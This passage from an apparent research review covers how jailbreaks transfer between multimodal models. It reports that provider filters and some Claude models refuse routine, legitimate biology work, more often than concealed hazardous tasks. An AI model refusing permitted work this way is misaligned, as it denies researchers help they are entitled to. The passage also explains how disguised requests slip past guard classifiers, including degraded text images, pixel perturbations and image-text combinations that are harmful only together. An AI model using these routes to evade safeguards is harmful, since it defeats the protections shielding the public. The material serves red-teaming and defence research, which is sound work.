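When the team turned the prompts into pictures of text, the suffixes' success rate fell sharply, to 4.9% on GPT-4o and 11.4% on Claude, while the readable rewrites still succeeded 38.4% and 19.2% of the time. This is probably because an optimiser picks an exact sequence of word pieces, and a picture doesn't deliver that sequence. On Mistral and Qwen, the suffix prompts still succeeded about three times in four as pictures, perhaps because those models would have answered many of the requests without any suffix. Readability doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the templates were just as readable as the rewrites but fell from 50% to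 zero on GPT-4o.

### What a model can read and what a person can read

The same study tested legibility by rendering every prompt as black text on a white background in twelve sizes. At 6 pixels, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time on GPT-4o, 1.2% on Claude, 15.0% on Mistral and 23.9% on Qwen. Success rose steeply up to about 10 pixels and changed little at larger sizes, which suggests that the text only needs to be large enough for the model to read.

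The threshold differs between models, which by itself limits transfer. At 8 pixels, the success rate on Mistral was 67.9%, about nine-tenths of its best rate (75.5%), while the rate on Claude was 10.5%, about half of its best (21.6%). Tilting the text shows the limit more clearly. People can easily read a page turned by 30 degrees, but the tilt cut success from 74.5% to 37.7% on Mistral, from 43.4% to 24.9% on Qwen, and by about half on Claude, presumably because these models misread the text. The rate on GPT-4o stayed at 6%, which left little room for a drop.

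Putting a prompt in a picture changes more than how the model reads it. Typed prompts succeed far more often than pictures of the same prompts on GPT-4o and Claude, though Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, found the reverse for most of the languages and models they tested.

Balakrishnan and colleagues looked for a way to predict success without running the target model. Some separate models, called embedding models, turn a picture or a piece of text into a vector so that the two can be compared. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the distance between them is:

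d = |picture vector − text vector|, so that d² = 2 − 2 × (cosine of the angle between them)

A distance of about 1.41 means the two embeddings are unrelated. With one embedding model, the average distance fell from 1.27 at the smallest font size to 1.09 at the largest, a rise in cosine similarity from about 0.2 to 0.4. Across the twelve font sizes, the correlation between distance and attack success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the embedding model and the target model.

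Each correlation uses only twelve points, and much of it must come from the few sizes too small to read. The distance indicates fairly well how legible the text is to a model, but it doesn't predict whether the attack will persuade. The automatically varied templates had the shortest distance of the four methods (1.07) but never succeeded as pictures on GPT-4o, while the rewrites had a longer distance (1.12) and succeeded most often there.

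In the follow-up, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) tried to change the distance directly. They started with pictures of text that they had shrunk, rotated, blurred or otherwise degraded until the attack mostly failed. They then made limited pixel changes that moved each picture closer to its text according to four embedding models, without using the target models. The pictures looked much the same afterwards, so a blurred picture stayed blurred.

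The team sorted failures by cause. With the smallest text, 35 of GPT-4o's 50 failures were reading failures and 10 were refusals. After the pixel changes, only 10 were reading failures, but refusals rose to 28 and just one attack succeeded. With heavily blurred text, by contrast, Claude's empty answers fell from 39 to 14 and successful attacks rose from none to 14 out of 50. On the same blurred images, Mistral's misreadings fell from 20 to 5 and the attack success rate rose from 52% to 72%.

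The changes could also make attacks less successful. With blur, noise and low contrast applied together, the attack success rate on Mistral fell from 86% to 74% after the optimisation, and refusals rose from 1 to 7.

The zero starting rates for GPT-4o and Claude call for some caution because the team chose only requests that had worked as typed text on both models and failed as degraded pictures on both. Models answer differently from one run to the next, so some of those failures might have succeeded on a second try with the same picture. A control with random pixel changes of the same size would have shown how much of the gain was real, but the paper has none. The shift in the kinds of failure is harder to attribute to chance.

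Cisco also concludes that an attacker could make pictures containing instructions that the target model can read but a text-extraction tool cannot. This is plausible, and it would matter for any filter that extracts text from a picture before screening it. But the team did not test any detection tools or human readers. They inferred this from their finding that models can come to read pictures that stay degraded to the eye.

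On rotated text, Claude's refusals fell from 27 to 19 and successful attacks on it rose from 0 to 11. Cisco takes this to mean that small pixel changes can weaken a refusal even when the model can already read the request. The drop in refusals does suggest that something besides readability changed, because clearer text made GPT-4o refuse more. But the drop was only eight answers in one setting, and Claude's empty answers also fell there.

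### Which kind of legibility counts

How easily people can read the content explains transfer the least. It correlates with transfer because people write most attacks and models learned to read from human material. When human and model legibility are separated, attack success depends on whether the model can read the content. Tilting text makes attacks fail on some models even though people can still read it easily, and blurred text starts working while it is still hard for people to read.

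An attack that puts its request in a picture works only if the model can read the picture, and any new model may fail to. An attacker who tests only on a model that reads images well will overestimate how well the attack transfers. Some of the transfer failures that people attribute to better safety training could be failures to read the image.

Shared meaning is the best explanation of why an attack transfers at all, since both models have to understand the request in the same way. Balakrishnan and Mendapara's images also fit this explanation, because optimising them towards the meaning of a sentence made them at least slightly more effective on models not used in the optimisation. Suffixes are the exception. They seem to weaken refusal without conveying any meaning, although they still depend on a request the model understands.

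The prediction about readable content should therefore be that an attack loses less effectiveness on a new model if both models recover the same request from it. Content that a person can read is a fairly good sign that both models will. A model that recovers the request may still refuse it, as GPT-4o did 28 times. The outcome depends on whether the model's safeguards recognise the request in the form in which it arrives.

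## How can a request keep its meaning and still get past a safety classifier?

A disguised request succeeds when the target model recovers its harmful meaning and the safeguard does not. The attacker gets a confused or irrelevant answer if the model fails to recover the meaning, and usually a refusal or a block if the safeguard recovers it.

### The two conditions

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, write this as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for an input x that will

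maximise harm(M(x)), subject to toxicity(x) < ε

M(x) is the model's answer, harm scores how harmful that answer is, toxicity scores how harmful the input looks, and ε is the toxicity score that triggers the filter. The harm term also covers the condition that the model understands the request, because a model that misreads a request will rarely give harmful help with it. The formula includes only one filter, but a commercial service may have several.

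The two conditions describe the typical case and aren't a strict definition. A guard classifier can recover the meaning of a request and still classify it as acceptable, and it can block an input it can't interpret because the input looks odd.

With that caveat, the room for attack is the set of inputs that the model understands and the safeguard doesn't. For any collection of disguised requests,

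P(only the model understands) = P(the model understands) − P(both understand)

Suppose the model recovers the meaning of 90% of disguised requests and the guard recovers 60%. Then between 30% and 40% of all the requests are understood by the model but not the guard, depending on how often both fail on the same request. If the guard recovers everything the model does, there are no such requests, however good the disguise. Wei and colleagues used the term safety-capability parity for the requirement that the guard match the model in this way.

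A stronger disguise therefore doesn't always help an attacker. It can keep both the safety classifier and the model from understanding the request, and even when the model does understand, its answer may be worse. A weak model's limited abilities also protect it to some extent. When Cisco's researchers made blurred text easier for Mistral's model to read, the model misread it less often and more attacks succeeded.

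An attack transfers only if the same disguise gets past the safeguards on both systems and both models still understand the request. That is more likely if the developers' safeguards have similar weaknesses.

### Why safeguards tend to understand less

Guard classifiers have to check a lot of traffic, so speed matters. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes Ant Group's guard for images and text, which takes 0.43 seconds per case when it answers directly and 7.28 seconds when it first reasons through every rule. The open guards in recent comparisons have between 2 and 12 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a flagship model.

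*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) proves that for some language models, no input filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably catch harmful prompts. The proof uses cryptographic time-lock puzzles, which a sender can make quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of step-by-step computing. A model that runs for long enough can open the puzzle and act on what is inside, but a faster filter can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

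The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and concerns a model constructed for the proof, whose behaviour the team concedes may be contrived. It rules out a general guarantee for filters that use little compute, but it doesn't predict how often filters miss requests in practice.

Ball and colleagues argue against building a filter as powerful as the model, because someone would have to align the filter, and anyone who could do so might as well use it in place of the model. This argument is less convincing in practice, since a model that only has to sort requests may be easier to make reliable than one that has to help with everything. They also prove a result about output filters that holds even for a filter that runs longer than the model, because judging the harm in an answer can itself be hard.

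Among today's small guards, size explains little. Bai and colleagues' smallest guard, with 2 billion parameters, scored 0.89 on a set of eight image-and-text benchmarks, and the 8-billion version scored 0.91. The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall R (the share of harmful items that the guard flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The small guard scored 0.85 before it was trained on the large guard's judgements. So training can make up for size, at least in this range. These results don't test the theorem, because all these guards are small.

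A guard that reads only text never receives the image, so even a very capable one cannot check the information the model gets from it.

A harmful request can also get past a classifier that checks one message at a time, because the harmful meaning may build up over a conversation. On a benchmark of image-and-text dialogues, the guard GuardReasoner-VL scored 0.57 when judging users' requests and 0.23 when judging the model's replies. LLaVAShield, a guard designed for such dialogues, scored 0.99 and 0.97. LLaVAShield and the benchmark have the same developers, so the size of its lead isn't reliable, but GuardReasoner-VL's low scores are still evidence of the problem. Some newer classifiers read the whole exchange for this reason.

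### Harm that exists only in the combination

Suppose a family sets up two filters, one for pictures and one for text, to keep a child from finding out what her birthday present is. A photo of a bicycle reveals nothing by itself, so it passes. The sentence "This is what you're getting on Saturday" names no present, so it passes too. When the child sees both, she learns that she is getting a bicycle.

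Each filter classified its part correctly. Making them stricter would mean blocking every photo of a bicycle or every mention of Saturday, including many innocent messages. Only a filter that checks the picture and the sentence together can tell this message from the innocent ones.

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues at Apple, 2026) measured how well models judge the safety of an image and text together. Human annotators labelled 8,187 pairs of real photos and written queries, rating the image, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. When all three were unsafe, the 17 multimodal models tested labelled the pairs correctly about 90% of the time. When both parts were safe but the combination was unsafe, they were right 20% to 55% of the time. Random guessing among three labels would be right 33% of the time, so the weakest models did worse than guessing, presumably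 because they relied on each part looking harmless.

In 34% of the wrong judgements about combinations, the model had labelled both the image and the text correctly, so these errors arose when it combined the two. The models also made the opposite mistake of rating harmless combinations too severely when one part looked alarming.

The weaker models did better when asked to examine the image, the text and then the two together. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 46% to 54%, but the better models hardly changed, and none scored above about 65%, compared with 91% for the human annotators. The test is limited because its newest models date from autumn 2025 and all 17 are general models acting as judges, which may do worse than a guard model trained for the job.

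Bai and colleagues tested guards on a benchmark with a split of attacks, including cases where each part looks harmless alone. The table gives the percentage of harmful cases that each system flagged on the main image-and-text split and on the attack split, and the percentage of its flags on the attack split that were correct.

| System | Harmful cases flagged, main split | Harmful cases flagged, attack split | Correct flags, attack split |
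|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7B | 92.5 | 37.1 | 80.0 |
| SafeGuard-VL, 7B | 81.0 | 42.8 | 89.6 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 66.8 | 68.0 | 91.3 |
| LLaVAShield, 7B | 99.7 | 97.7 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B (a general model) | 97.1 | 26.9 | 94.0 |
| SingGuard, 2B | 98.6 | 92.1 | 91.2 |
| SingGuard, 4B | 96.9 | 67.3 | 84.5 |
| SingGuard, 8B | 99.6 | 91.7 | 89.3 |

GuardReasoner-VL, SafeGuard-VL and the general model caught most harmful cases on the main split but missed more than half of the attacks. LLaVAShield caught nearly all of the attacks, but about four in ten of its flags were wrong. Based on a calculation from the published figures, it flagged roughly 38% of the harmless cases, which would make it hard to use on ordinary traffic.

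SingGuard's results deserve some caution because the same team built the guard and the benchmark and generated examples for both with similar methods. But the results do show that a small guard can learn to judge combinations when its training includes them. The 4B version did much worse than the 2B version, which suggests that this ability is rather fragile.

Older benchmarks often missed the problem. *VLSBench* (2024) found that in several widely used ones the text alone revealed the harm, so models could pass after text-only safety training. In *CSR-Bench* (2026), Liu, Shi and colleagues likewise warn that a model's safety behaviour can depend on cues from the image or the text alone.

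### Is safety weaker for images than for text?

*PolyJailbreak* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "safety asymmetry" for the common claim that adding an image weakens a model's safety across the board. The paper's main contribution is an automated attack that succeeded on over 95% of requests on commercial models including GPT-4o and Gemini. But the attack adapts to each model and changes the text as well as the image, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of adding an image. The paper's measurements of asymmetry come from two open models.

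LLaVA's developers kept training its language model while teaching it to use images, whereas Llama 3.2-Vision's developers left the language model unchanged and added new layers for images. The study tested both models on 400 harmful requests, each with a similarly worded harmless counterpart, and paired the requests with various images, including a blank white one.

They looked first at how well each model's internal representations separated harmful requests from harmless ones:

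separation = (distance between the centres of the two groups) / (average distance within a group)

A blank white image reduced this distinction from 0.45 to 0.34 in LLaVA and from 1.88 to 0.93 in Llama, measured five layers from the output.

Images changed the models' behaviour in opposite directions, though. LLaVA gave harmful answers to 37% of the requests as plain text and to between 63% and 76.5% with an image, depending on the image. Llama's rate fell from 24% as plain text to between 3.5% and 15% with an image. The paper reports that Llama's rate rose with images, but that figure pools the text-only and image versions. It is higher than the rate for any single version, so it must count a request as successful if any version worked. The extra attempts explain the rise, so it doesn't show that images make Llama more vulnerable. Llama's separation also fell by about half and LLaVA's by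 a quarter, so the model that lost more separation didn't become less safe.

Wang, Li and colleagues propose two causes. One is that training a language model to handle images can damage the refusals it learned from text. When they tested models on text alone, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 45% of the requests, and Vicuna, the language model it was made from, did so for 36.5%. This fits the proposal, but LLaVA's text-only rate in the later experiment was 37%, almost the same as Vicuna's. Unless the setups differed, the difference between the two models is about as large as the difference between two measurements of LLaVA.

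The other proposed cause is that safety constraints on images themselves are weaker, because developers have less safety data on harmful images and pictures are more ambiguous than sentences. This is plausible and consistent with VLSU's results on combinations, but VLSU didn't test the effect of more safety data.

*MSTS* (2025) pairs each of 400 image-and-text prompts with a text-only prompt that has the same meaning. The open model MiniCPM-2.6 answered unsafely on 7.3% of the combined prompts and 2.5% of the text-only ones. GPT-4o's rate was 1.0% on both. MiniCPM also understood the combined prompts less well, and its poor understanding of images seems to have hurt its safety, although in other cases poor understanding protects a model.

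*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared harmful prompts with and without an accompanying image on eight models from four developers. The overall attack success rate was 31% with images and 35% with text alone. Only three of the eight models had a higher rate with images, and for two of those the difference was one or two percentage points. GPT-4o's rate was 9% with images and 30% without.

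Results for guard classifiers are also mixed. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 multimodal guards on seven image-and-text tasks and four text tasks. Every guard had a lower average F1 on the image-and-text tasks, by 3 to 43 points (median about 6). But the two sets of tasks contain different requests, and the image-and-text ones may be harder. Bai and colleagues' largest guard did slightly better on image-and-text benchmarks (0.91) than on text ones (0.87 and 0.88), so the deficit isn't inherent to guards.

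The evidence therefore suggests that many models and guards do poorly when they have to combine the image and the text to find the harm, but it doesn't support a general rule that images make models less safe. Studies that attach a picture to an openly harmful sentence mostly test the model's text safety, which probably explains why their results differ from those of studies where the harm depends on both the image and the text.

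### Do separately built guards miss the same requests?

If different companies' guards had the same blind spots, a disguise that got past one would tend to get past the others. There is good reason to expect some overlap, because guards are often built from related general models, and a guard inherits much of what its base model can and can't read. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), GuardReasoner-VL is built from Qwen2.5-VL, and Llama Guard 4 is a cut-down version of Llama 4 Scout. The SafeAtlas guards are built from Qwen3-VL.

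A new guard can also pick up the mistakes of existing ones. Wang, Zhu and colleagues labelled the requests and responses in their training set with three existing guards. An item got the most confident safe label, "safe core", only if all three classified it as safe. A disguised request that fooled all three would have received that label, and the new guard would have learned the same mistake. Human reviewers checked 4,500 items and found 94.3% correct, so such mistakes can't be common, but requests that fool every guard would be a small share of any dataset.

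The direct evidence that guard models share blind spots is weaker than the reasons to expect it. *ThinkGuard* (2025) notes that Aegis Guard, a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard, behaves much like its parent, but supports this with only a few example outputs. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that guards share weak subjects. On rules drawn from Instagram's policies, their average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. An average that low means that most guards do badly on the subject, though not necessarily on the same requests.

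*TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards on text and found that one class of disguised request lowered their accuracy more than any other, whether they were judging the prompt, the model's reasoning or its final answer. Two of the strongest guards had F1 scores of only 35% and 30% on the final answers. The guards could share this weakness because they were built from related models and data, or because the class is hard for any small model, and an attacker would benefit in either case.

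The three guards that labelled the SafeAtlas data often disagreed about the same request or response. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the guards differ partly in ability and partly in where they draw the line between safe and unsafe. Even so, guards that often disagree about borderline requests can all miss a well-disguised one.

On Bai and colleagues' attack split, GuardReasoner-VL missed about 63% of the harmful cases and Llama Guard 4 missed about 32%. The published figures give each guard's misses separately, so they don't show how many cases both missed. If the misses were independent, both guards would miss about 20% of the cases (0.63 × 0.32). If Llama Guard 4 missed only cases that GuardReasoner-VL also missed, both would miss about 32%, and adding GuardReasoner-VL would catch nothing extra. If the misses never overlapped, the two guards together would catch every case.

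## Why does specialised knowledge matter as a target?

Attacks that succeed across models supposedly target specialised knowledge, such as biology, chemistry or network security. This matters for two reasons. First, a jailbreak is serious when it gives an attacker expert help that is hard to find elsewhere, whereas one that produces insults is mostly an embarrassment. Second, safeguards may miss specialist requests because these often have legitimate uses, and a classifier must tell a researcher from someone with harmful intent who asks in nearly the same words.

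Specialised knowledge could help an attack transfer only by making the request harder for safeguards to catch. The answer's value to the attacker doesn't help the request get past a classifier, and may even make that harder, because developers guard the most dangerous subjects most closely. Timm and colleagues name biological weapons and offensive hacking as the areas where developers have put the most effort into safeguards.

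### Requests with only one use

To separate the two ideas, a test needs requests whose harm nobody disputes. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) released 179 such requests, called *ClearHarm*, through FAR.AI in June 2025. They had found that many requests in older test sets ask for things that some developers' rules allow, such as medical advice or arguments for extreme political opinions. Others involve areas such as graphic violence, where developers can reasonably set different limits.

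Older sets also contain many dual-use requests, where a legitimate question would get similar information. One example from StrongREJECT, a widely used set of 313 harmful requests, asks for a bot that automates hate speech on social media. Without the word "hate", it is an ordinary programming question, and ChatGPT answered it in detail. That answer would still help someone spread hate speech.

ClearHarm includes only "single-use" requests, meaning requests for information that is useful only for attacking people or systems. A model should refuse these whatever the wording or context. The team asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to propose kinds of request that models should refuse, and picked five categories of weapon: biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber. The team then had Claude write examples, telling it to avoid dual-use information and use the same mix of sentence types in each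 category. The post describes no review by subject experts, so the claim that every request has only one use rests largely on the judgement of Claude and the team.

Hollinsworth and colleagues reported that attacks do worse on ClearHarm than on older sets, but their post gives no figures. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) provided some soon afterwards. The paper mainly presents an attack on layered defences, which succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm requests, and on 33% when the team developed it on a different set of defences. It also tested older attacks on both StrongREJECT and ClearHarm. The table shows the success rate, in percent, of an attack that rewords requests more persuasively, used against the open model Qwen3-14B with various classifiers screening its inputs and outputs.

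| Classifier | StrongREJECT | ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 99 |
| Gemma 2, a general model with instructions and examples | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen3, a general model with instructions and examples | 33 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 13 |
| WildGuard | 41 | 64 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47 | 77 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57 | 84 |

With no classifier, the attack did much better on ClearHarm, so clearer harm did not make this model refuse more. The scoring may explain part of the rise. An answer counted as a success only if the judge gave it full marks for being specific and convincing, and technical questions probably invite specific answers more than requests for propaganda do.

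WildGuard and the two Llama Guards look worse on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT, mostly because the undefended model allows more successful attacks on ClearHarm. WildGuard let through 63% of those successes on StrongREJECT (41 out of 65) and 65% on ClearHarm (64 out of 99), and the shares for the two Llama Guards changed about as little. The share fell sharply for the other three classifiers, from 51% to 1% for Qwen3. Removing the ambiguity thus helped the classifiers that could use the clearer distinction, but did little for the rest. Another attack went from 4% to 100% against WildGuard.

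In FAR.AI's summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), the same team argues that the dual-use questions in StrongREJECT keep the attack's success rate from falling below a certain level, and that the 0% success rate on ClearHarm is the better guide to the risk from weapons requests. The team got that 0% with every classifier set to block 15% of ordinary requests, a rate it calls impractically high for most uses.

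### How ambiguity makes a weak attack look general

A floor of this kind can make an attack that hardly works appear to transfer. Suppose a share a of the requests in a test set become acceptable to any model after light rewording, and the attack succeeds on a share s of the others. Its measured success rate is:

ASR = a + (1 − a) × s

Suppose 30% of the test requests are not truly harmful and count as successes on any model. If the attack works on 5% of the truly harmful requests on the surrogate model, its success rate there is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 33.5%. If it works on none of them on another model, its rate there is 30%. The attack appears to keep about nine-tenths of its success on the new model, although none of its ability to defeat safeguards carried over.

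Sending the original requests without any attack finds those that models answer as they stand, but not those that models refuse as written and answer once someone has softened them. Whether an answer to a softened request is a jailbreak is debatable. It helps with the original purpose, so it fits the usual definition, but no safeguard failed, because the developer wants the model to answer the softened question.

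Repeated attempts raise the baseline success rate further. The persuasive attack in the table had 40 tries at each request and needed only one success. If a model answers a borderline request one time in twenty, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one answer in 40 tries is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

Lenient judges also overstate transfer, as Angell and colleagues found, sometimes by a lot. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three open models on the same 50 requests and scored the answers in three ways. One attack translated the request into languages that models know poorly. A judge that looked only for stock refusal phrases gave it success rates of 92%, 100% and 96% on the three models, which would be nearly perfect transfer. A judge that scored how specific and convincing each answer was gave it 2%, 6%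 and 0%. When the team read the 50 answers selected from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. When the models got the plain requests with no attack, even the stricter judge counted 24% of one model's answers as successes and none of the other two models' answers.

The stricter judge was a language model that nobody had checked against human labels for this study, so its low scores may be somewhat inaccurate. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers define success explicitly and give every attack the same number of responses. For ambiguous requests, researchers also have to specify whose rules make the request harmful, or two teams can disagree about whether the same answer means the attack succeeded.

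### The same words from a researcher and a misuser

A classifier on a live service has to decide about ambiguous requests, which test designers can leave out. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current safeguards handle such requests in biology. It includes 61 routine tasks that come from published research and often contain alarming vocabulary. Another 46 tasks look like ordinary laboratory work, but their attached data contain a hazard that only analysis would reveal.

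The team ran these tasks on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine, legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the provider's filters, before the model had reasoned about the task. With GPT-5.5, these filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

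Across the 16 combinations, the two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91, which Wintermute and colleagues attribute to filters that react to surface wording. The correlation alone doesn't establish that, since a provider that is strict about everything would produce it too. The better evidence is that legitimate tasks with alarming words were refused more often than hazardous tasks without them. A filter that assessed the biology correctly would have refused the hazardous tasks more often. The concealed tasks are a hard test, though, because a filter that reads only the prompt never receives the attached file.

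*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) also found refusals on textbook diagnoses of inherited disease and on questions from medical students' exams, far from the content that Anthropic says its biology and chemistry classifier targets. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a molecular biologist's question about a laboratory method for clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds, while Claude Opus 5 and four open models answered it. The second report covers only one question, but both describe refusals by models from Anthropic, which has some of the strictest safeguards in biology, and they show that such safeguards can block legitimate questions.

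Developers have chosen different compromises. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers depend on the answers. It also reports that Claude's restrictions hindered government researchers during a disease outbreak.

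The text of a request is sometimes not enough to determine whether a model should answer it. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, had experts write 542 biology questions and sort them by risk. They think models should refuse 249 of these for all ordinary users, always answer 144, and answer the remaining 149 only for verified researchers. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes a control set of requests that models should plainly refuse. Each must concern an officially high-risk subject, be specific, and show no defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose. Real misusers have every reason to claim such a purpose, which is why academic and professional framing is a common jailbreak technique.

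Even a human investigator with the whole account history may be unable to tell whether a user means harm. According to *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (Tom's Guide), Anthropic closed several accounts in 2026 without knowing whether the users' intentions were benign. It acted because they were working on sensitive subjects and had hidden their locations and the purpose of their work. A classifier that checks a single request has no evidence of either kind of concealment.

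### Ten commercial models, tested with text

If specialist subjects were hard for every safeguard, models from different developers should fail at similar rates on them. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested ten commercial models on 200 requests of their own, 50 each on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on 180 from an existing benchmark. They sent each request directly, in a disguised form, and inside a role-playing story. Two human raters judged the answers.

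Success rates for individual combinations of model and attack ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for Mistral Small. Averaged over the attacks, Claude Opus 4 gave harmful answers 13% of the time and Mistral Small 94%. On the team's own requests, the typical rate over the ten models was 33.8% for direct requests, 51.5% for disguised ones and 86.0% for the story. The four domains differed much less, from 55.1% for nuclear to 71.3% for chemical.

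On these requests, success depended most on the developer, then on the attack, and least on the domain. Every request came from a specialist domain, so the study cannot show whether specialist requests succeed more often than others. Its measure of success may also be loose, because it reports success rates even for the benchmark's harmless questions, and the story doubled those too. The team works for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security.

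The comparison dates from the second quarter of 2025 and used only text. Developers have since replaced the models, and results on these subjects change fast. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models in July 2026, a few weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of correct refusals had risen by 28 points and GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15.

No 2026 study appears to have compared several developers' models specifically on image-based attacks in these domains. The closest is FAR.AI's July 2026 test, in which Timm and colleagues included text turned into pictures among their techniques but didn't separate the attacks that used it in their headline figures. The gap between developers was as wide as a year earlier. They estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by randomly combining techniques costs about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only two of the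 four flagship models where they found any.

Other work covers images but leaves out either misuse or a comparison between companies' models. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) showed Amazon's own models pictures of the structures of 105 chemicals that experts had labelled dangerous, safe or contested. The model had to recognise the chemical before it could judge the question. The newer Nova 2.0 Lite handled dangerous queries more safely than Nova Premier, but the study tested no other company's models. *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety* (2026) has 300 pictures with chemical hazards, but it tests whether a model notices a danger to the user, not whether it refuses someone who intends misuse. *Beyond Text* (2025) covers the four weapons domains in text, images and audio, but it dropped the kinds of sample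 that had little effect on its target models, so its success rates will overstate how often such attacks work.

### Does the target explain transfer?

Specialised knowledge matters as a target mostly because it explains the severity of attacks. Where models do share a weakness on specialist subjects, it seems to involve requests whose harm is debatable, and an attacker who needs clearly harmful help benefits less from it.

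Timm and colleagues built a set of requests that comes close to testing whether technical language hides danger from models. It has 180 technical requests that never state a harmful aim and 180 simpler ones whose harmful aim is obvious. Experts reviewed the technical requests to check that no innocent rewording would serve the same purpose. If technical language hid the danger, models should have answered many of these requests without any jailbreak. They didn't, even in chemistry and explosives, where the experts partly disagreed about how harmful the requests were. Every model judged almost every request in those two domains harmful and refused it.

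Half of each domain's 72 requests were technical and half plain, so a jailbreak that met the 75% bar for universality had to succeed on at least half of each kind. The counts of universal jailbreaks therefore can't show whether models complied more readily with technical requests. Many expert-built jailbreaks worked in three or more of the five domains, which is hard to explain by anything special about one subject. But an attack's success can also depend on the subject. Ten universal jailbreaks worked for biology on Grok 4.3 and none did on Grok 4.5, although the newer model was about as vulnerable or more so in the other four domains.

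The best evidence for the hypothesis about specialised targets comes from Marshall and colleagues, who put their questions to 52 models directly, with no jailbreak. Correct refusals ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but almost all the models did badly on one theme, whose name the team withheld. Most models answered every question on it, and it accounted for over 40% of the mistakes of the four strictest. The hypothesis predicts a gap shared by so many developers. But the gap could also mean that developers disagree with the benchmark about whether the theme is dangerous, in which case it is another ambiguous request.

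Outside that theme, strict models tended to refuse nearly everything that lenient ones refused, and more. A specialist request that gets past a strict model will therefore usually get past a lenient one, but success on a lenient model is little evidence of success on a strict one. This pattern is unhelpful to attackers, who would normally develop an attack on an open model, because the open models were all in the more lenient half of the ranking.

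An attacker may not need a jailbreak that transfers across models if a lenient model will already answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 questions that it should have refused, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. But the benchmark didn't score whether the answers were accurate, and a lenient model can fully replace a strict one only where it knows as much. An attacker therefore still has reason to jailbreak the strict model for questions that the lenient one gets wrong, which are likely to be the most specialised.

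## Which features matter when the others are held fixed?

Two attacks usually differ in several ways at once, such as where the request appears, how the accompanying text frames it, and what else the picture shows. Researchers therefore can't tell from a ranking by success rate which difference mattered. The competitions had the same problem because teams combined features freely. To measure one feature's effect, a researcher has to change only that feature and keep the request, the model and the scoring the same.

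### Why attack rankings disagree

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if both estimate the same quantity and the judge measures it accurately. In their medical analogy, survival rates of 65% and 40% don't show that the first treatment is better if doctors counted survivors after two years for one treatment and after three years for the other.

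Nguyen and colleagues give an example of how much the first condition matters. On the open model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and one that sets the request in a story succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 answers from the model, and the story attack only one. When the team limited both to five answers, the story attack led by 50 percentage points. They also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

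Rankings also change with the model. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026, *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*) ran four published image attacks against five models, using the 313 StrongREJECT requests. One attack disguises the text in the image so that the model has to decode it. Its two versions succeeded on 81% and 83% of requests on GPT-4o, 96% and 95% on Gemma 3 4B, 90% and 41% on Qwen3-VL-8B, and 78% and 39% on GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a small model that reasons before it answers. Neither version exceeded 2% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

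An attack that surrounds the request with distracting pictures did much worse on GPT-4o (28%), Gemma (60%) and Qwen (29%), but it was the best of the set on GLM (84%) and Claude (32%). No other attack got above 3% on Claude. FigStep scored 0% on GPT-4o, 1% on Claude, 13% on Qwen, 29% on Gemma and 73% on GLM. An attack that invents a visual setting to match the request scored 26% on GPT-4o, 3% on Claude, 24% on Qwen, 57% on Gemma and 67% on GLM.

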